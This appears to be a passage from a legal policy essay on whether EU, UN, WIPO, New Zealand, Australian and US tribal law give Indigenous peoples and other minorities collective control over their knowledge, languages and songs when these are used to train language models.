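One could argue that European law already deals with group harm. Organisations can sue without naming victims, the association can complain in its own name under Article 85 of the AI Act, and Article 27 requires some assessments to cover groups. The largest developers must also consider effects on society as a whole. On this view, the association needs lawyers and a willing regulator more than it needs new rights. Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the AI Act was a response to threats to societal as well as individual interests.

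On a pessimistic reading, these laws nearly always treat a group as a number of individuals. The GDPR protects data subjects, the copyright directive protects rightholders, and representative actions protect consumers. Article 27 of the AI Act comes closest to recognising groups, but its purpose is to protect fundamental rights, most of which the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives to individuals. The July amendments to the Act follow the same pattern. A new Article 4a lets developers process data on ethnic origin, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Recital 9 justifies this by the need to protect "natural persons", and the article creates no duty to look for bias.

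One way to decide between these views is to remove every individual complaint from the test case. Suppose each Sámi author had licensed their work to the company, the texts contained no personal data, and the chatbot led to no Sámi person being treated worse. The association would still object that nobody asked the Sámi as a people and that the portrayal is demeaning. Neither the GDPR nor the copyright directive would give it a claim. It could complain under Article 85 of the AI Act but would have no breach to report. Only the rules on systemic risk might apply, and the company would be the first to judge whether they did.

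These laws mainly protect individuals rather than groups, although their procedures have become more open to organisations. Those procedures may well be enough for aggregated harm, such as a company's misuse of the personal data of a thousand Sámi. They do much less for collective harm to the Sámi as a people, because an association can bring a complaint but these laws give the Sámi people no right on which to base it. Any such right would have to come from elsewhere, such as the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

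### Proposed repairs

Smuha's *Beyond the individual* proposes rules for AI modelled on European environmental law. Under that law, people don't always have to own land beside a river to go to court to protect it, and authorities must publish information and consult the public before approving certain projects. Smuha's proposals include mandatory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and access to the courts without proof of individual harm.

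Article 85 of the AI Act already lets any organisation complain but doesn't guarantee a decision. By contrast, when a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a chatbot, the AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines to act. With only a small change to the Act, the EU could extend this rule to representative institutions such as the Sámi parliaments, which could then at least challenge the reasons for a refusal.

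The AI Office also has to write a template questionnaire for the assessments under Article 27. The questionnaire could include questions about which affected groups the municipality or company consulted, through which institutions, and what changed as a result. These questions would make it harder to leave the Sámi out unnoticed, though they can't create a legal duty to consult. The assessments don't become mandatory until December 2027, so there is still time to add them to the template.

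Neither change would apply to the company that trained the model. To cover that company, the Code would have to list risks to minority languages and cultures among its examples and require companies to consult the communities concerned before deciding that a risk isn't systemic. The Code's chairs recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, which would make the first due in mid-2027.

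Companies would probably object that they can't consult every minority in Europe about every model, and that public-interest complaints would let any small association claim to speak for a people. Two limits would answer much of this. Companies could begin with peoples that have elected institutions, and consult them once about a family of models instead of before each release. The law could require complainants to show whom they represent and how, as environmental organisations in many countries must before they can sue. Looser communities would gain less from these rules, because they often have no institution that could meet such a test.

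## Indigenous peoples' rights in international and national law

Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples provides the kind of collective right the Sámi lacked under the European laws. It gives Indigenous peoples the right to keep, control, protect and build on their heritage, what they know by tradition, and their cultural expressions, such as songs, stories, designs and ceremonies. The article's examples include oral traditions and knowledge of plants, so it covers the medicine the elder described on the radio. It also covers a people's intellectual property in all of these, as the Parliament of Australia's *The commercial opportunity of protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property* notes.

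The right belongs to the people as a whole, so nobody has to show that a particular member lost anything. Under Article 11, states must also provide redress, which may include restitution, when others take a people's cultural or intellectual property without free, prior and informed consent or in breach of the people's own laws.

### The legal force of Article 31

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later announced their support. The Declaration is a resolution rather than a treaty, so states don't ratify it and no international court enforces it. Some of its articles restate duties that states already have under binding treaties, but few of those treaties contain much about control over knowledge.

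A state can give the Declaration more force in its domestic law. A 2021 Canadian statute, for example, commits the federal government to making its laws consistent with the Declaration. Even then, Article 31 places duties only on states, so a company in California has no duty to an Indigenous people under that article until a legislature passes a law that applies to companies.

### UN advice on AI

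The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples has seven independent experts, according to CADE's *UN expert mechanism to discuss Indigenous Peoples' rights in conflict and AI*. Its draft study of May 2025, *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data*, finds a right to access and control data "implied" in Article 31 and twelve other articles of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. That wording is fair, because the Declaration doesn't mention data.

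The study defines Indigenous data as information in any format that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or may affect them. By that definition, a tourist's blog post about the Havasupai is Indigenous data. A right to control all such data would let a people suppress criticism and ordinary journalism. The experts accept that rights cannot apply uniformly to every type of data or data holder, but they don't explain where the limits are.

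Their advice to governments is more specific. They recommend purpose-made laws to protect Indigenous data sovereignty, and they ask companies to respect Indigenous data governance when using data in generative AI. They also recommend that states hold AI producers and users accountable for violating intellectual property rights. This last recommendation would achieve little under existing law, which doesn't treat most shared knowledge as anyone's property.

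The Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, which advises the UN's Economic and Social Council, recommended in its *Draft report* (2025) that UN bodies working on AI include Indigenous peoples in their processes, and offered to help those bodies find experts. A 2026 study by the Forum's former chair, Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, dealt mainly with AI's environmental effects. It also warned that drones and mapping tools can reveal where sacred sites are, according to Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026).

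In July 2026 the Expert Mechanism held a panel on AI. An automatic transcript from the United Nations records that Maren Nystad Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway asked for "real influence" over how others collect and use data about Indigenous languages and culture. A Russian legal scholar proposed a complaints mechanism for violations involving AI. The European Union's statement, *19th Session* (2026), supported both Indigenous data governance and free, prior and informed consent, although the EU's own AI Act requires neither.

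### What patent applicants must disclose

In May 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted a treaty on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. It would bind the states that join it. Genetic resources are materials from plants, animals or microbes that are or could be valuable because of their genes. The associated knowledge is what a people knows about these materials, such as which leaf treats a fever.

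Suppose a supplement company applies for a patent on an extract of the elder's plant. If the invention is based on the plant, the company must name the plant's country of origin or, if it doesn't know the country, the source. If the invention is based on the tribe's knowledge, the company must name the people or local community that provided it or, if it doesn't know where the knowledge came from, declare that. An invention counts as based on the knowledge only if the knowledge was necessary for the invention and the invention depends on it.

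Countries must have effective and proportionate penalties for applicants who fail to disclose, but must generally let them correct the omission first. Countries may not cancel a granted patent solely for a missing disclosure unless the applicant acted with fraudulent intent. The patent could therefore survive even if the tribe proved that the company left out the disclosure by mistake. Xu (2026) recommends combining stricter sanctions with better incentives.

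The treaty also doesn't require the company to get the tribe's consent or pay the tribe. The Expert Mechanism notes that a provision on sharing benefits could come up again when members review the treaty.

Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* lists four countries that had joined the treaty by August 2026: Malawi (December 2024), Uganda (July 2025), Albania (March 2026) and Peru (July 2026). The treaty takes effect three months after the fifteenth country joins, according to IISD. The first four took just over two years, and at that rate the other eleven would take about six more. The pace may pick up. In ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026), the law professor Chidi Oguamanam reports unofficial signs that several more countries are preparing to join, but sees no strong interest yet among industrialised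 countries and calls the United States a "staunch opponent".

### Songs, stories and the unfinished WIPO talks

The treaty would not apply to a developer that trains a language model on a people's songs or stories, even if every country joined. The duty to disclose arises only when somebody applies for a patent, and a developer doesn't need a patent to train a model. Even if the developer did patent a training method, the invention would not depend on any particular song. The treaty also covers only knowledge associated with genetic resources, so it excludes creation stories and laments.

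A language model could even weaken the treaty where it does apply. If the supplement company learned about the plant from a chatbot answer that didn't mention the tribe, it might truthfully declare that it doesn't know who provided the knowledge. The treaty relies on somebody being able to trace knowledge from a people to an inventor, and training a model usually prevents that.

A WIPO committee that began work in 2000 is holding separate negotiations on songs and stories. Its mandate for 2026 and 2027 is to finalise an agreement on traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, "without prejudging the nature of outcome(s)". In July 2026 members still disagreed about whether to write one text or two and whether the result should be binding. Several developing countries regretted the lack of momentum. According to Oguamanam, some members used information sessions and requests for further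 studies to delay the talks. Industrialised countries, led by the United States, also opposed using WIPO's budget to pay for Indigenous representatives to attend, so the representatives have to rely on a voluntary fund. The talks were due to resume in the autumn.

Drafts in these talks have offered stronger protection to secret or sacred material than to material already widely known. This seems sensible, but it could disadvantage a people whose songs are already on the web without its permission, because a company could cite their wide circulation as a reason to protect them less.

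### The Waitangi Tribunal on Māori knowledge

New Zealand has studied these questions for longer than most countries. The Waitangi Tribunal is a permanent commission that investigates whether the Crown (the New Zealand state) has broken the Treaty of Waitangi, which the Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. The Crown can reject most of the Tribunal's recommendations.

In 1991 six people from different iwi lodged a claim with the Waitangi Tribunal, known as Wai 262, about Māori control over native plants and animals, knowledge and culture. In its 2011 report, *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei*, the Tribunal found that intellectual property law protects authors and inventors but largely ignores kaitiaki, the guardians of a treasure. It proposed a commission that could make binding decisions on complaints, but did not recommend giving kaitiaki ownership. Anyone could object to an offensive or derogatory public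 use of Māori works or knowledge, and kaitiaki could also object to commercial uses that were not offensive.

The Tribunal distinguished a "taonga work", such as an ancestral song with its own history and identifiable kaitiaki, from a "taonga-derived work", which has a Māori character but no kaitiaki. The distinction works quite well for language models. If a company trained a product on a song, the song's kaitiaki could argue that this was commercial use. They would have a much weaker case against the company if its chatbot wrote a new song in a vaguely Māori style, unless the new song was offensive.

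The Crown has not created this commission. In 2019 it began a programme to address Wai 262 across government, but no general law has followed. It has given narrower roles to two Māori committees. One advises on patents that may draw on traditional knowledge. Under a 2022 law, the other can block exclusive rights in a new plant variety if they would harm kaitiaki relationships. Like the WIPO treaty, both measures apply only when somebody seeks exclusive rights, so a developer that copies material just to train a model doesn't come before either committee.

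Another law, passed in 2016, recognises te reo Māori as a treasure of iwi and Māori, but doesn't let them stop a company from modelling the language. A 2014 statute requires anyone who publishes the haka *Ka Mate* commercially to credit its composer, Te Rauparaha, and his tribe, Ngāti Toa. The tribe can ask a court to declare that someone has broken this rule but cannot claim damages. Parliament had to pass a special law to secure attribution for one haka, so protecting a whole culture this way would be slow.

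### Data that crosses borders

The second claim, Wai 2522, concerned a Pacific trade agreement now called the CPTPP. Its electronic commerce chapter limits a government's power to restrict transfers of data abroad or to require companies to keep data on local computers. In 2021 the Tribunal found that the governance of digital data affects the integrity of Māori knowledge, which the Crown has a duty to protect. It concluded that the Crown had breached the Treaty by accepting these rules without adequately protecting Māori interests. The Crown had pointed to exceptions in the agreement, including one for measures that favour Māori, but the Tribunal didn't consider them sufficient. The Tribunal made no recommendations, and New Zealand remains bound by the agreement.

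This finding matters for training data because a future law requiring iwi consent before Māori recordings leave the country would have to fit within those exceptions. Another member of the agreement could challenge the law as a trade barrier. New Zealand might win, but the risk gives cautious officials a reason to prefer guidance to legislation.

Governments have mostly produced guidance. The New Zealand Government's *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI* recommends that agencies consider whether Māori data are tapu (sacred or restricted) or noa (free from restrictions), and look for opportunities to share decisions with iwi "where sensible". In its example, an official wants to use a public chatbot to prepare a presentation about Māori. The official should first find out whether the material counts as Māori data, then read the chatbot's terms on privacy and training. If still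 unsure, the official should consider not using the chatbot.

This is good advice for preventing new leaks from government offices, but agencies don't have to follow it, and it doesn't apply to a company that scrapes a Māori radio archive. Te Kāhui Raraunga told the Expert Mechanism that government agencies had made only limited use of the data governance model that Māori experts designed for the public service.

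### Australia's planned law

The Australian government wants a stand-alone law on what it calls Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property. The Office for the Arts' *Protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property* reports that the government has committed $13.4 million over four years, appointed an expert working group of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and met with communities from March to June 2024. In mid-2026 the government was still "exploring legislative options". IP Australia, its intellectual property agency, had warned that such a law would be "a complex and long-term project" and suggested an interim strategy.

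One aim of the proposed Australian legislation is to stop sales of fake Aboriginal art and souvenirs. A rule written for boomerangs made in overseas factories might not apply to a language model trained on thousands of Aboriginal stories, because the developer doesn't sell the stories themselves. More promisingly, the Law Council of Australia's *A new legislative framework* (2024) describes the rights to be protected as belonging to a group rather than one person. If the law follows this view and counts training as a use, a community could object without first finding an individual whose copyright the developer had infringed.

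In 1998 an Australian federal judge ruled on a textile company's copying of a painting by John Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist. The judge held that the Ganalbingu did not own the copyright, but that the artist owed them a duty not to use the painting in ways that broke their customary law. If he had failed to act against the copying, they might have been able to sue. The ruling would help a people when one of its members holds the copyright and refuses to enforce it, but not when a university has inherited the rights to its songs from an anthropologist.

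The state of Victoria goes further by letting community organisations apply to register stories, rituals or ecological knowledge. Anyone who then knowingly uses the registered material commercially needs consent from the relevant Aboriginal body. The law excludes anything widely known to the public. As with the WIPO drafts, a community would need to register a story before it spread and describe it well enough for officials to know what they were protecting.

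### Navajo research permits and the edge of the reservation

Some Indigenous peoples regulate research under their own laws. Since the 1990s, the Navajo Nation, in the southwestern United States, has required researchers who study people on its territory to get a permit from its review board. The board reviews studies before they start and results before they are published. Its rules treat the data as the Nation's property. If the Havasupai had run a similar system in 1990, ASU would have had to explain the schizophrenia research to a tribal body as well as to individual donors.

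A permit system works when the researcher has to visit, but a crawler can copy a Navajo radio archive from a server in Virginia without anyone entering the reservation. American courts rarely let tribes regulate non-members, even within a reservation, on land that non-members own. In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed two main exceptions, for non-members who enter into contracts or similar dealings with the tribe and for conduct that threatens the tribe's government, economy or welfare. A tribe might argue that losing control of its ceremonies threatens its welfare, but courts have read this exception narrowly, and it is doubtful that it covers conduct outside the reservation.

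The exception for contracts is more useful, because a developer that wants good recordings or a site for a data centre may agree to tribal law and tribal courts in return. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* reports that Traci Morris, who directs the Tribal Nations Policy Institute, uses the term "tribal digital sovereignty" for a tribe's authority over its models, code, contracts and data centres as well as its data. Developers could face a separate set of rules from each of the 575 federally recognised tribes. They already deal with many national and state laws, but a small tribe would probably get a company's attention more easily if it adopted the same contract as its neighbours.

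### Peoples without a state's recognition

Most of these laws apply to a people only if a government accepts that it exists. Victoria deals with registered Aboriginal bodies, and tribes that the United States doesn't recognise generally lack the powers that the Navajo Nation has. Under the WIPO treaty, each country applies the disclosure rule through its own patent office.

The Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue (2025) reports that many states, particularly in Africa and Asia, still struggle with the concept of Indigenous peoples, and that some fear recognition would divide the nation. China, home to many of the Wa and the Hani, denies that it has any Indigenous peoples. An Uchinaanchu speaker from the Ryukyu Islands gave the joint statement in Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026). Japan recognises the Ainu as Indigenous but not the Ryukyuans. Several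 Ryukyuan languages are endangered, and a language model could easily treat them as incorrect Japanese.

Official records can also omit a people's claims. The Expert Mechanism cites a submission about India, where a programme to digitise land records dispossessed Adivasi (Indigenous) communities because it didn't account for land they held collectively. A training-data register that listed only authors and publishers would similarly omit communities' claims to stories they hold collectively.

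Albert Barume, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples, argues that Indigenous land rights "do not originate from State authority or recognition" (Te Ao Māori News, *Indigenous land defenders are being killed. AI is scraping their knowledge*, 2026). The same reasoning applies to knowledge, which Indigenous peoples also held before the states around them existed. This is persuasive as a moral argument, but a court in Japan, for example, will still look for a basis in Japanese statute.

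State recognition helps a developer identify whom to ask, but a company can consult a people without a government's permission. The Expert Mechanism advises companies as well as states to recognise Indigenous authority over data. A developer could already ask Ryukyuan language groups about its recordings. It would have to check whom those groups represent, as it would with a recognised council.

### Migrants, dialect speakers and stateless minorities

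Mixtec farmworkers in California belong to an Indigenous people whose home is in Mexico. They keep their Article 31 rights in California, but neither California nor Mexico is well placed to protect recordings they make in Fresno. Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact's *EMRIP19* (2026) asked the Expert Mechanism to report on Indigenous peoples living in non-Indigenous territories, a topic that would include such cases.

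Other minorities can't simply claim the same rights. In 2026 the Permanent Forum told two health agencies to stop grouping Indigenous peoples with others, according to the International Indian Treaty Council's *IITC Highlights Important Recommendations in the Draft Final Report* (2026). The separation is understandable, since Indigenous claims rest partly on earlier occupation of the land and on colonisation, and governments might use a broader category to weaken those claims. But it leaves other minorities, such as Turkish speakers in Berlin, without a comparable right over their language.

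European minority-language law also leaves gaps. The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages excludes the languages of migrants and dialects of a state's official language, so it doesn't protect a speaker of Bavarian whose dialect a chatbot "corrects" into standard German.

Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, covers more people than Indigenous peoples alone. It protects the right of members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities to enjoy their culture and use their language with others in their group. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, considers that this includes migrant workers and that a minority can exist whether or not the state recognizes it. The Rohingya, most of whom Myanmar refuses to treat as citizens, would therefore qualify in any country that has joined the treaty, though Myanmar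 has not. But the right belongs to individual members, and it protects their use of their language without giving anyone control over how a company uses it.

### Dissenters within a people

Recognition strengthens whoever speaks for the people, including a council that wants to keep the elder off the air. The Declaration gives her people the right to control their heritage, but it also requires respect for everyone's human rights.

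The Human Rights Committee considered a similar conflict in *Kitok v. Sweden* (1988). Ivan Kitok, a Sámi man, had lost his membership of a Sámi herding village, and Swedish law let the village decide whether to take him back. The Committee held that a restriction on one member needs a reasonable and objective justification and must be necessary for the survival and welfare of the minority as a whole. It had grave doubts about how Sweden had treated Kitok but found no violation, partly because the village still let him graze his reindeer.

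On that test, a council could probably stop the elder from describing a restricted ceremony to a company that trains models. It would find it harder to justify banning her from recording everyday conversation in her own language, which could hardly endanger the people's survival. But there might be no outside court to apply the test. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear a woman's discrimination claim against her tribe over its membership rules. An American elder in a similar dispute would usually have to persuade a tribal court or the council that restricted her.
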